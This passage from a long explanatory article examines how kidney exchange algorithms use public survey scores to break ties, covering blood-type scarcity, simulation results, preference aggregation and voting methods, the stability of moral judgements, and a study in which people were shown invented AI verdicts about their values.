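| Underdemanded | O–A, O–B, O–AB, A–AB, B–AB |
| Overdemanded | A–O, B–O, AB–O, AB–A, AB–B |
| Self-demanded | O–O, A–A, B–B, AB–AB |
| Reciprocally demanded | A–B, B–A |

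The article defines an underdemanded pair as one with a type O patient, a type AB donor, or both. Taken literally, this definition includes a pair with an O patient and an O donor, which belongs in the self-demanded class. The table uses the stricter definition in *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets* (2018).

Among underdemanded pairs, high-scoring patients found matches substantially more often than under the standard algorithm, and low-scoring patients substantially less often. In the other three classes, the two algorithms matched pairs at about the same high rates. The gap in match rates between YRH and OFC patients must therefore be wider among underdemanded pairs than in the whole pool, which includes the easier pairs that the scores barely affected.

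These pairs are hard to match because of their blood types. Type A blood has one marker, type B has another, AB has both and O has neither. A patient can't accept a kidney with a marker the patient lacks. In an underdemanded pair, the donor has more markers than the patient.

Now go round a ring and count markers. Each patient must have at least as many as the donor whose kidney they receive, and in an underdemanded pair the patient's own donor has more still. If every pair were underdemanded, the count would keep rising and the last donor could never give to the first patient. Self-demanded and reciprocally demanded pairs leave the count unchanged. Only an overdemanded pair brings it down, so every ring that helps an underdemanded patient needs at least one. (A chain can do without, because it starts with an altruistic donor and doesn't have to close.)

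Overdemanded pairs are scarce because the donor's blood type suits the patient, so most of these donors can give to their own patient directly. They need an exchange only if something else prevents the donation, such as the patient's antibodies. An O patient with an A donor normally does need an exchange, so the pool has many pairs like this and few overdemanded pairs that could help them.

Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, worked out what this means for large pools, and the Duke team took its blood-type classes partly from their work. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) summarises the result: under certain assumptions about blood types and antibodies, almost every large pool has a best matching in which AB–O pairs go into rings of three and the remaining overdemanded pairs swap with their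 underdemanded counterparts. The only pairs left over are underdemanded, because there are not enough partners for all of them.

The supply of partners thus limits how many underdemanded patients can get a kidney, and the scores determine which ones do. Suppose there are 80 O–A pairs, ten with each profile, and 32 A–O pairs to swap with them. If we ignore antibodies, 32 of the O patients will get a kidney. If the software breaks ties at random, they will include four patients with each profile on average. If it uses the scores, they will be all ten patients with each of the top three profiles and two of the ten ORH patients. These numbers are invented, and the example exaggerates the effect because everyone is present at once. In the simulation, pairs came and went, so a low-scoring patient sometimes had no rival for a kidney.

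In the easier classes, a patient who loses a tie will usually get another chance. The B patient left over in the three-pair pool only needs another A patient with a B donor to join. So losing the tie matters relatively little in the example Freedman and colleagues use to introduce tie-breaking.

The results suggest that the scores rarely kept patients in the easier classes from getting a kidney, but low-scoring patients in those classes may still have waited longer. The experiment measured how many pairs eventually found a match, not how long they waited, so a patient who spent an extra year on dialysis would count the same as one matched on the first day.

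The rule of saving the most people also puts O patients with AB donors at a disadvantage, whatever their scores. Such a patient can swap only with an AB patient who has an O donor. That AB–O pair could instead join a ring and help two other underdemanded patients, as in the four-pair pool above. The Duke algorithm therefore tends to pass over O–AB pairs, even when the patient is YRH. The national exchange's extra points for O patients and AB donors partly make up for this.

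### Order and size

The team also wanted to know whether the size of the gaps between scores mattered, given that a gap measures agreement and not importance. Freedman and colleagues tried a set of weights with the same order but tiny, equal steps:

| Profile | Original score | Equally spaced weight |
|---|---|---|
| YRH | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| YRC | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| YFH | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| ORH | 0.070 | 0.997 |
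| YFC | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| ORC | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| OFH | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| OFC | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The team ran another 20 five-year simulations and found very little difference in how often each profile got a match. Other weights with the same order also made little difference. The team's poster concluded that the order of the weights matters, but the differences between them don't.

This makes sense if most ties are between one patient and another. If two matchings differ only in that one includes a YRC patient and the other a YFH patient, any weights that rank YRC higher will select the first. Different weights will also agree when the matchings differ by several patients, if those patients can be lined up one-to-one so that each patient in one matching ranks at least as high as their counterpart in the other. Two-way swaps between overdemanded and underdemanded pairs mostly produce choices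 like these, because each swap takes one patient from a queue of similar pairs.

The size of the scores can affect who is matched when patients have to be chosen in groups. Suppose the only AB–O pair can form a ring either with an O–A pair and an A–AB pair, or with an O–B pair and a B–AB pair. The rings can't exchange members, because an A donor can't give to a B patient, or a B donor to an A patient. Suppose also that the first ring would save a YRH patient and an OFC patient, and the second would save two YRC patients. The first ring has the higher total under the original scores, as worked out earlier, but the second has the higher total under the equally spaced weights, by 1.998 to 1.993. These totals leave out the AB patient, who is in both rings. The example is not from the article, but the sums use its weights.

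The simulations suggest that such cases are too rare, or too evenly balanced, to change the overall rates much, though the patients in the ring that lost would still be worse off. According to the article, slightly different pairs entered the pool under each set of weights. If the team had run both sets on the same arrivals, it could have counted how many individual patients the change affected.

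### What the constraint prevents

The finding that the size of the scores hardly matters depends on using them only to break ties. If the software maximised the total score instead, one YRH patient (1.000) would outweigh four YRC patients (0.945 in total).

Such a trade is possible even with rings limited to three pairs. Suppose compatibility allows only three rings. One joins a YRH patient with pairs P and Q2, another joins P with two YRC patients, and the last joins Q2 with two more YRC patients. The software can choose the YRH ring, which saves three people, or the other two rings, which together save six. The patients in P and Q2 get kidneys either way, so the choice is between one YRH patient and four YRC patients. Without the constraint, the software would choose the YRH ring under the original scores, saving three people instead of six.

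No respondent said they wanted this, since they only chose between two individuals. The totals become absurd lower down the ranking. By the unrounded scores, one YRH patient would outweigh 361 OFC patients. These figures are also not in the article.

Without the constraint, the equally spaced weights would behave very differently from the original scores. Four YRC patients would total 3.996, far above 1.000 for one YRH patient. A matching with one more patient would always have the higher total if the smaller matching had at most 141 patients. These weights therefore come close to prioritizing the number of patients matched even without the constraint, while the original scores do not. If the team had dropped the constraint, the third experiment might well have shown a large difference.

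The constraint is a moral choice, and the survey did not test it. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* takes it as obvious that matching as many pairs as possible is better, all else being equal. But all else is often not equal, and Freedman claimed in her thesis, without survey evidence, that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. She suggested asking people to compare groups of different sizes, estimating weights from their answers, and removing the constraint so that patients' characteristics could outweigh the number of matches.

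Until somebody does that, the constraint is a sensible safeguard because it keeps a statistical quirk of the scores from reducing the number of planned transplants. But it doesn't protect a low-scoring patient from losing out to a single higher-scoring rival, which is how most of the harm among underdemanded pairs would occur.

### What a simulation with invented patients can show

A simulation is a good way to find out what a rule does when its parts interact. These simulations showed that the scores leave the overall match rate unchanged but can nearly double one group's chances relative to another's, neither of which is apparent from reading the integer program. Repeating each simulation 20 times makes it unlikely that one odd sequence of arrivals produced the pattern, but it can't correct a mistaken assumption about the patients.

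Freedman and colleagues expected their main conclusion to hold in a real exchange, and saw no obvious reason why different data would change it. Their claim about scarcity is convincing because it follows from blood types, but it is less certain that little would change for everyone else.

The reason for doubt is that many patients have antibodies that make them hard to match. In *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets*, more than 40 per cent of patients in overdemanded pairs had less than a 5 per cent chance of being tissue-compatible with a random donor. *On Matching and Thickness in Heterogeneous Dynamic Markets* (2016) likewise reports that a large share of patients in American exchanges have antibodies against many donors. Among patients whose own donor had a compatible blood type, these hard-to-match patients outnumbered the easy-to-match ones.

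Such a patient may be in an "easy" class by blood type and still wait a long time for a suitable kidney. If one appears and a higher-scoring patient with plenty of other options could also use it, the Duke algorithm may give it to the higher-scoring patient. The experiment grouped results by blood type and profile, so an average for the easier classes could hide losses among these hard-to-match patients.

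The simulations compared the Duke scores only with arbitrary tie-breaking, but the national exchange gives extra points to patients whose antibodies rule out nearly all donors. Replacing those points with the Duke scores would remove that priority. The simulations do not show how the scores would perform against the national points or alongside them.

The mix of profiles could also change the size of the effect. A young, healthy patient gains most from a high score when competing with patients who are old or ill. If nearly everyone had the top profile, they would mostly compete with each other, and the scores would have little effect on who was matched. The article does not report how common each profile was in the simulated pool.

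The simulated hospitals also cannot change their behaviour. Ashlagi and Roth note that hospitals can arrange easy exchanges internally and send only their hard-to-match pairs to a shared pool, and that some already did. A hospital with a 70-year-old O–A patient might respond to the scores by arranging a swap with one of its own A–O pairs, which would deprive the shared pool of a scarce O donor. The simulation does not show how long a transplanted kidney would last, or whether patients and donors would still join an exchange that ranked them this way.

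Researchers could fairly easily close some of these gaps by replaying past match runs with the Duke scores, as the national committee did with its point schemes, if the records included the relevant patient details. That would show how the scores affect patients with many antibodies, but not how hospitals would respond.

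## What should an algorithm do when people disagree?

With a single list of scores, the profile that a modest majority prefers can win every tie. In the Duke survey, 62 per cent of respondents gave the kidney to the young heavy drinker (YFH) over the old light drinker (ORH), while the other 38 per cent, about 110 people, chose ORH. YFH has the higher score, so the algorithm picks YFH whenever a tie comes down to these two patients, just as it would if everyone had agreed.

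Rachel Freedman raised this objection to her own earlier work in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, a workshop paper she wrote at the University of California, Berkeley. She pointed out that the single list always puts YRH ahead of YFH, although some respondents chose YFH. She proposed an algorithm whose priorities vary roughly as people's do.

### A fresh set of weights for each pair

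Freedman borrowed the Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes model, which economists use to study demand for products such as cars and breakfast cereals. Shoppers care about different things, so the model estimates a whole spread of tastes. In her version, the shoppers are the people an exchange serves and the products are the patients. The value a person places on giving a kidney to patient v is:

U(v) = β₁·young(v) + β₂·rare(v) + β₃·healthy(v) + ε

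- **young(v), rare(v) and healthy(v)** are each 1 or 0. They are 1 if the patient is 30, rarely drinks and has no other major health problem.
- **β₁, β₂ and β₃** are the weights one person puts on those features. Across the population they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean holds the average weights. The covariance records how much people differ on each feature, and whether those who care more about one also tend to care more about another.
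- **ε** is a random error, which allows someone to make a choice that their weights would not predict. Freedman calls its distribution "type-II extreme value", but the formula she fits is the one that follows from type I.

Suppose one person's weights are 2.0 for youth, 1.5 for light drinking and 1.0 for health. Without the error, this person values YFH at 3.0 and ORH at 2.5, and would choose YFH. Someone with weights of 1.0, 1.8 and 0.9 would value YFH at 1.9 and ORH at 2.7, and would choose ORH.

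To find μ and Σ, the software looks for the values that make the survey answers most probable. For respondent k, the probability of all 28 answers together is:

L(k) = E[ Π exp(V(chosen)) / (exp(V(i)) + exp(V(j))) ]

Here V is the value of a profile without the error term, the product runs over the 28 pairs, and E averages over all the weights that respondent might have. This formula treats all of a person's answers as coming from the same weights, whereas the Bradley-Terry calculation treated all 8,092 choices as independent. If Σ were zero, everyone would share the same weights, and the formula would reduce to the attribute-based Bradley-Terry model.

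The bell curve is a strong assumption. If half the population cared only about age and the other half only about drinking, the curve would peak at moderate concern for both, which nobody in that population would have.

For each new pair that enters the exchange, the software draws one set of weights from the fitted distribution. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, so the donor's own views play no part. The software uses them to score every patient who could take a kidney from that pair's donor, adds a separate random error for each patient, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. As before, it then maximises the total score among the plans with the most transplants.

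### Grading the algorithm by its own draws

Freedman compared this method with the single-score algorithm and with one that weights all patients equally, running 50 five-year simulations of each. All three matched about 62 per cent of patients. The random draws still favoured the popular profiles, but less than the single scores did, and every profile's match rate fell between its rates under the other two algorithms.

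Her main measure was the recipient's rank among the eight profiles, ordered by the weights attached to the donor's pair, from 1 for the favourite to 8. The median across runs was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with single scores and 4.06 with equal weights. If the eight profiles had been equally common, an algorithm that ignored them would have averaged 4.5, so the simulated pool probably contained more of the popular ones. Switching from equal weights to single scores achieved about half of the total improvement.

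Freedman concluded that random draws satisfy people's preferences better. But part of the gain comes from how she measured it, because she computed the ranks from the same draws that her algorithm was designed to satisfy. The other two algorithms never used those draws.

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer profile P to profile Q, and one patient of each type is competing for a kidney. The single list always picks P. A randomly chosen judge would rank P first 70 per cent of the time and second otherwise, so the winner's average rank is 1.3. The random-draw method picks a judge and gives the kidney to that judge's favourite, so the average rank is 1.0 if the same judge grades the result. A second, independent judge would agree with the first only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so if the second judge does the grading, the average rank is 1.42, which is worse than the single list's 1.3.

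The same reversal would probably happen in the full simulation. If independent judges graded the results, the average rank would depend only on which profiles got kidneys, and more kidneys went to the popular profiles under the single scores. Freedman could have checked this by drawing a second set of weights for the grading or, better, by holding back some respondents and grading with their answers.

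Random draws may still be worth using because they give minority views some influence, even if they lower average satisfaction. But the rank results are weak evidence for the method, so the case for it has to be based on fairness.

### Fair to patients, or proportional to opinion?

Random draws help some patients. Under the single list, an ORH patient always loses to a YFH patient. If the fitted distribution matches the survey, the same patient would win about 38 per cent of those contests under random draws. Over three contests, each with a separate draw, the patient would have about a three in four chance of winning at least one.

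Yet the 38 per cent reflects a count of opinions, not how strong the patient's claim is. When two patients have equally good claims, a coin flip is fair because it gives them equal chances. A random draw weighted by public opinion comes close to a coin flip only when opinion is almost evenly split, as it was between YFC and ORH (151 to 138). An OFC patient would be chosen over a YRH patient about 5 per cent of the time, because 14 of the 289 respondents chose OFC. If those 14 respondents chose carelessly, their mistakes would occasionally give the OFC patient a kidney that would otherwise have gone to the YRH patient.

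A defender of drawing the weights at random could reply that when reasonable people disagree, every view should sometimes prevail, and that this is fairer than letting the largest group always decide. That is a good argument that the method is fair to the people surveyed, but it is harder to explain to a patient who missed out on a kidney because the software happened to draw weights that ranked her second.

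The method also adds randomness unrelated to the patients being compared. In the three-pair pool from earlier, the type A patient gets a kidney whether the swap is with YFH or with ORH, so under the single list that patient's score doesn't affect the choice. With random draws, a different donor supplies that kidney in each swap, so the algorithm scores the same patient with two different sets of weights, and the difference can affect which swap it chooses.

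Suppose the weights drawn for the type A patient's pair give ORH 0.6 and YFH 0.4. The weights drawn for the YFH pair give the type A patient 0.9, and those drawn for the ORH pair give the same patient 0.5. The swap with YFH totals 1.3 and the swap with ORH totals 1.1, so YFH gets the kidney, even though the only draw used to compare ORH with YFH favoured ORH. These numbers are invented, but the problem comes from how the algorithm adds scores. Using one draw for a whole day's matching would avoid this, but one set of values would then decide everything that day.

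### Letting models of people vote

Conitzer and colleagues had suggested building a model of each person and having the models vote. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues turned this idea into a working system for self-driving cars. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should hit. About 1.3 million people had made more than 18 million choices between two outcomes, with each outcome described by features such as the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.

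The researchers fitted a separate set of weights for each person, then averaged them into one summary model. In a dilemma, the system picks the outcome that scores highest under the average weights. They proved that any voting rule meeting a few mild conditions would count that outcome among its winners, if the voters' rankings followed the summary model's distribution. Despite the paper's title, the car uses weights averaged in advance instead of holding a vote among the individual models, because it can't evaluate a million models in a split second.

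On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model picked the same winner as a Borda count 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Averaging therefore lost little compared with voting by the individual models. This agreement doesn't measure how accurate those models were, and each person had answered only about 14 questions. In tests with artificial voters, the team identified the right winner 84 per cent of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92 per cent with 100.

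More careful voters may help. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, on a system for allocating donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. Noothigattu and colleagues report that models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. A kidney exchange could use the same approach because it has far more time to decide than a car does, but the models would have to choose between whole matchings.

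Averaging weights and counting votes can give different results. Take three people choosing between YFH and ORH. Both patients are otherwise healthy, so only youth and light drinking matter:

| | Weight on youth | Weight on light drinking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 2 | YFH |
| Person 2 | 3 | 2 | YFH |
| Person 3 | 1 | 6 | ORH |
| Average | 2.3 | 3.3 | ORH |

YFH wins a majority vote by two to one, and a random draw would pick it two-thirds of the time. But the average weights favour ORH, even after rescaling each person's weights to the same overall length, because the first two people only slightly favour youth, while the third strongly favours light drinking.

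Perhaps strong feelings should count for more. But weights inferred from choices, like the Bradley-Terry scores, are a poor measure of how strongly people feel.

### Was the Duke method a vote?

Freedman and colleagues describe their scoring as one way of aggregating people's moral judgments, and it puts the profiles in the same order as a Borda count would. Each respondent compared all 28 pairs, so if a respondent's answers were consistent, the number of times they chose a profile equals the number of profiles they ranked below it, which is the number of Borda points they gave it. The direct scores order profiles by total wins, and in the simulations the order was nearly all that mattered. Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the Duke method, unlike theirs, involved no explicit aggregation of preferences and no voting.

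The Duke algorithm ranks ORH above YFC, as a Borda count would, even though YFC narrowly won when respondents compared the two directly. A majority vote on this pair would choose YFC, and following the choice of one respondent drawn at random would favour YFC 52 per cent of the time.

Freedman and colleagues justified pooling the answers by placing it in a tradition that treats votes as noisy evidence of a right answer. Suppose one patient really should come first, and each respondent independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing that patient. A majority of 289 respondents would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a respondent drawn at random. If this view of the survey is right, random draws waste most of the information in it.

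But if people disagree because they hold different values, there is no error to cancel out, and always following the majority needs some other justification. The survey could help to distinguish careless mistakes from differences in values. Mistakes should be scattered among respondents, while a difference in values should lead the same people to favour older patients repeatedly. This would not settle the matter, because a person can also be consistently wrong. The fitted covariance Σ is directly relevant because it measures how much people's weights differ after allowing for random error, but Freedman's paper does not report it.

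When two patients differed only in how much they drank, 96 per cent of people preferred the lighter drinker. Near-unanimous results like this look like a shared judgment with a few mistakes or dissenters. The close splits when people had to weigh age against drinking look much more like real disagreement. An algorithm could reasonably use the scores where nearly everyone agrees and an ordinary coin flip where opinion is divided.

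### The tyranny of the majority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what happens to minorities when a system averages people's weights. They imagined a population with two groups, where everyone within a group has the same weights and the minority makes up a share α of the population. They then asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

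They treated each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The average arrow is:

C = α·D + (1 − α)·A

where D is the minority's arrow and A the majority's. Only the direction of C affects which option wins. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows at an angle of φ degrees disagree about φ/180 of all choices. The minority's share of the disputes is the angle between C and A divided by the angle between D and A.

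For a minority of 30 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and it falls furthest short when it disagrees most with the majority. When the two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's arrow without turning it.

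The problem gets worse if people answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction so that the average exactly matches the majority's true preference. Feffer and colleagues proved that in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30 per cent minority, such an outcome exists only if the angle between the groups' preferences is below about 155 degrees. They also argued, less formally, that these results don't require members of a group to conspire.

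The two-group model is deliberately extreme, and its figures don't transfer directly to the Duke study, which pooled choices instead of averaging weights. The strategic problem is still relevant because the Duke team wanted patients, donors and surgeons involved in any real scheme, and they might gain by exaggerating, unlike the paid survey workers. A group that cared slightly more about age than drinking could answer as though only age mattered. Feffer and colleagues note that switching to a Borda count would not necessarily prevent this.

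They considered two other methods. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in their model it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. In a random dictatorship, the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority wins in proportion to its size. Economists have long found this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked.

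Freedman's method is close to a random dictatorship with a new dictator for each pair, although the dictators are drawn from a fitted curve rather than from the respondents. Because the dictator changes so often, no one person's values govern the whole exchange, but each patient's chances may still depend on only a few draws.

### Taking turns

In a later reply, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) keep the idea of voting models but change the voting rule. They note that under ordinary voting, a group of 51 per cent of voters that votes the same way every time gets 100 per cent of the decisions. They wanted a group with 20 per cent of the voters to get at least 20 per cent of the decisions, provided its members always agree on an option.

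One of the rules they studied, Sequential Phragmén, can do this when decisions arrive one at a time. In effect, it tracks which voters have got their way and gives more weight to those who have done so less often than their numbers warrant. If 60 per cent of voters always favour the young heavy drinker and 40 per cent the old light drinker, the first group wins about three ties in every five. Random draws would give the same long-run share but depend much more on luck.

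The researchers tried their rules on the Moral Machine data, with a model of each of 197 countries as a voter. They generated 100 dilemmas designed to cause disagreement and let each country's model vote for its favourite option. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. This model mostly matched ordinary voting rather than blending the countries' views, making the same decision in 84 per cent of the dilemmas. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and left the less satisfied countries better off.

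The combined model is closer to the Duke method than the two-group model is, because the Duke team also trained one model on everyone's answers. Its result suggests that pooling data doesn't prevent majority rule. But this was one small experiment on deliberately divisive cases, and the same country models supplied both the votes and the grades. Ordinary voting used the same votes and did about as badly as the combined model, though, so that overlap can't explain the whole difference.

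Chandak and colleagues do not solve the problem of strategic voting, because no proportional rule of this kind can guarantee that voting honestly is always in a voter's interest.

Taking turns is fair to voters because the same voters are there for every decision, so a group that loses today can win tomorrow. But kidney patients change from one decision to the next, so a 70-year-old who loses a tie gains nothing when a different 70-year-old wins the next one. Her own chances would also depend partly on who won the last few ties. Proportional voting therefore shares influence among the public more reliably than random draws do, but it is no better at showing that an individual patient got a fair chance.

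All of these methods also need accurate models of what people think. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation, found that simple models often misrepresent how individuals decide, and warned that combining them cannot produce an accurate picture of the group. It proposed pairing in-depth discussion with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to work through a policy question. Feffer and colleagues also wanted debate alongside any voting rule. The Duke researchers could have asked some of the 151 people who chose YFC and some of the 138 who chose ORH to meet and explain their choices to each other.

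## Are people's answers stable, and does a scoring model fit how they decide?

Every method so far, from the single list of scores to proportional voting, uses answers that people gave once. These methods assume that people would answer much the same way next week and that a sum of weights describes how they choose. Several members of the Duke team later tested both assumptions, usually with kidney patients as the example.

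### Asking the same question for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients a day, five days a week for two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped which side each patient appeared on and reordered the patients' features so that fewer people would notice the repeats. They expected participants to agree almost unanimously on three of the six pairs and to disagree on the other three.

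They ran two studies, neither of which used the eight Duke profiles. Patients in the first differed in decades of life gained, child dependents, past drinking and serious crimes. Patients in the second differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weight and the hours they could work afterwards. In one hard case from the second study, patient A was underweight, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years and would gain ten years of life. Patient B was obese, had no dependents, had waited three years and would gain twenty.

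The schedule was demanding, and many people dropped out. The analysis covers those who answered at least half of the 600 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability, meaning how often a person made the choice that they themselves made most often:

| Repeated pairs | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
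|---|---|---|
| Six easy pairs, both studies | 99.0–99.7% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Two pairs in the first study that proved easier than expected | 92% | 93.9–95.3% |
| Hard pair, first study | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Hard pair 1, second study | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard pair 2, second study (described above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard pair 3, second study | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People almost never changed their answers in easy cases, but in hard ones they went against their own usual choice 10 to 14 per cent of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent and its discussion gives 10 to 15.) Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

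The measure makes people look steadier than they were. It can't fall below 50 per cent, and someone who flipped a coin at each of twenty showings would score about 59 per cent on average. It also doesn't measure how likely a person is to change their answer from one survey to the next. Based on the averages and spreads in the second study, a person asked about a hard pair on two separate occasions would answer differently roughly one time in five.

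The samples were small and American, and the participants had nothing at stake. Those who stayed for two weeks may also have been more careful than those who left, in which case ordinary survey respondents would change their answers more often.

### Close calls

Neither carelessness nor rushing seems to explain the changes. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and for every repeated pair they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. On the hard pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in the case described above.

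The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either. One easy pair differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did, but its stability was 99 per cent. Stability seemed to depend on how close the person judged the two patients to be. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the hard pairs, people with a bigger gap gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

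Part of this correlation comes from the method. The researchers estimated each person's weights from all their answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so if someone wavered on a pair, the model would tend to score the two patients similarly. But the hard pairs made up only about a tenth of the questions, so this probably explains only a small part of the correlation.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different days agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Models can disagree even when the person is perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to train an accurate model. To estimate this effect, the researchers simulated respondents who always followed a strict rule. Models of these respondents' separate sessions agreed 88 or 89 per cent of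 the time, so more than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person may come from having too little data.

Models of different people agreed 73 to 75 per cent of the time, only about six percentage points less often than models of the same person on different days. The small gap surprised Boerstler and colleagues, but they had trained each model of a person on all of that person's sessions, and each model of a single day on a tenth as much data. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably have been wider.

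### Letting people flip a coin

Some people who waver between two patients may simply not want to choose. The Duke survey forced them to. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when they have a way out. They showed 15 pairs of patients to two groups on Mechanical Turk. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of children. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, and the other, of 62, could also choose to flip a coin. (The paper's appendix gives slightly smaller groups, but the vote totals fit these numbers.)

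People who could choose a coin flip did so 30 per cent of the time. If they did so only when they saw the patients as equal, forcing them to choose should split those votes evenly. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patients 77 per cent of the votes, but the group that had to choose gave them 83 per cent. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89 per cent, which is too high. Both differences from 83 per cent were statistically significant, although the test treated each person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 people.

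If the two groups were otherwise alike, these totals imply that people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced to choose. Many of them must have had a leaning they preferred not to act on.

The clearest case is the tenth pair, where an apparent consensus weakened once people could flip a coin. When people had to choose, 54 picked one patient and 6 the other. With a coin flip allowed, 35 of 62 people chose it, 22 picked the first patient and 5 the second. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for two patients whose only difference is that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Nearly everyone forced to choose gives the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most people flip a coin if they can.

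This weakens the earlier suggestion that an algorithm could use the scores wherever nearly everyone agrees. Near-unanimity in a forced choice may show only that people can see which patient a small difference favours. In the Duke survey, 96 per cent chose the lighter drinker when the patients differed only in drinking, one drink a month against five a day. That gap was much wider, so fewer people would probably have asked for a coin flip, but the survey did not measure how many.

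However, giving people the option to flip a coin didn't change which patient led in any of the 15 pairs. That option is therefore less relevant to the order of the Duke profiles than to whether people want that order to decide who gets a kidney.

### Why people flip

McElfresh and colleagues then compared several explanations for indecision. They gave each participant 40 random pairs. As before, one group could flip a coin and the other could not, and each group ended up with 132 people. In the first group, 26 people never used the coin, which left 106 to analyse.

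Each explanation became a small model. A person places a value u on each patient, which is a weighted sum of the patient's features, and has a threshold λ. The model gives a score to each response: choosing patient i, choosing patient j or flipping the coin. The probability of a response is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all three.

| A person flips when | Score for choosing i | Score for flipping | Best fit for |
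|---|---|---|---|
| The patients seem nearly equal | u(i) − u(j) | λ | 29 people |
| One patient seems far better | u(i) − u(j) | Twice the size of the gap, minus λ | 11 |
| Both seem weak candidates | u(i) | λ | 8 |
| Both seem strong candidates | u(i) | Twice the lower value, minus λ | 22 |
| Neither is clearly better on every feature | i's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0 |

In the first model, if λ = 0.8 and the gap is 0.5 in favour of patient i, the scores are 0.5 for i, −0.5 for j and 0.8 for the coin. The person therefore flips the coin about 50 per cent of the time, chooses i 37 per cent of the time and j 14 per cent. If the gap grows to 2, the chance of a flip falls to 23 per cent.

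The last column counts the people whose answers each model predicted best when trained on 20 answers and tested on the other 20. A small neural network was best for another 30 people, a standard choice model for 5 and random guessing for 1. Most earlier work had assumed that people change their answers only when the patients seem equal. That explanation fitted more people than any of the other four, but still only about a quarter of people.

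The differences in accuracy were small. The "nearly equal" model typically assigned about 43 per cent probability to the answer a person chose, the "both strong" model 44 per cent and the standard model 41 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three responses. With only 20 answers per person, some of the best fits must be due to luck. The second model is especially odd, since few people would say they flipped a coin because one patient was much more deserving. McElfresh and colleagues were also surprised by its success.

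Still, the reason someone changes their answer affects how an algorithm should treat the change. Someone who sees two patients as equal won't mind which one the software picks, but someone who thinks both have a strong claim may believe only a lottery is fair, and would object if the software used their slight leaning to break the tie.

### A made-up verdict from a machine

If many people have only weak leanings, it might be possible to sway them. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told people on Mechanical Turk that an AI model had worked out what they cared about in kidney allocation. There was no model, and the researchers assigned the supposed findings at random. Participants then chose between pairs of patients. In every pair, one patient had a longer life expectancy and the other had more dependents, so the share of choices for the patient with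 the longer life expectancy showed which factor a participant put first.

In the first of three studies, 91 people judged ten pairs, read the verdict they were given, and then judged the same pairs again. Their judgements did not change. Chan and colleagues suspected that people had already settled on a rule by the time they read the verdict. In the second study, 322 people therefore read the verdict before making any choices, after completing a short questionnaire that an AI could plausibly have analysed. The third study, with 369 people, attributed some of the verdicts to "expert psychologists".

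| What people read before choosing | Choices for the longer-lived patient | p-value against no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Second study: no verdict | 45% | |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 0.056 |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 0.31 |
| Third study: no verdict | 40% | |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 45% | 0.15 |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | 60% | below 0.001 |
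| AI: you care more about dependents | 42% | 0.67 |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | 42% | 0.75 |

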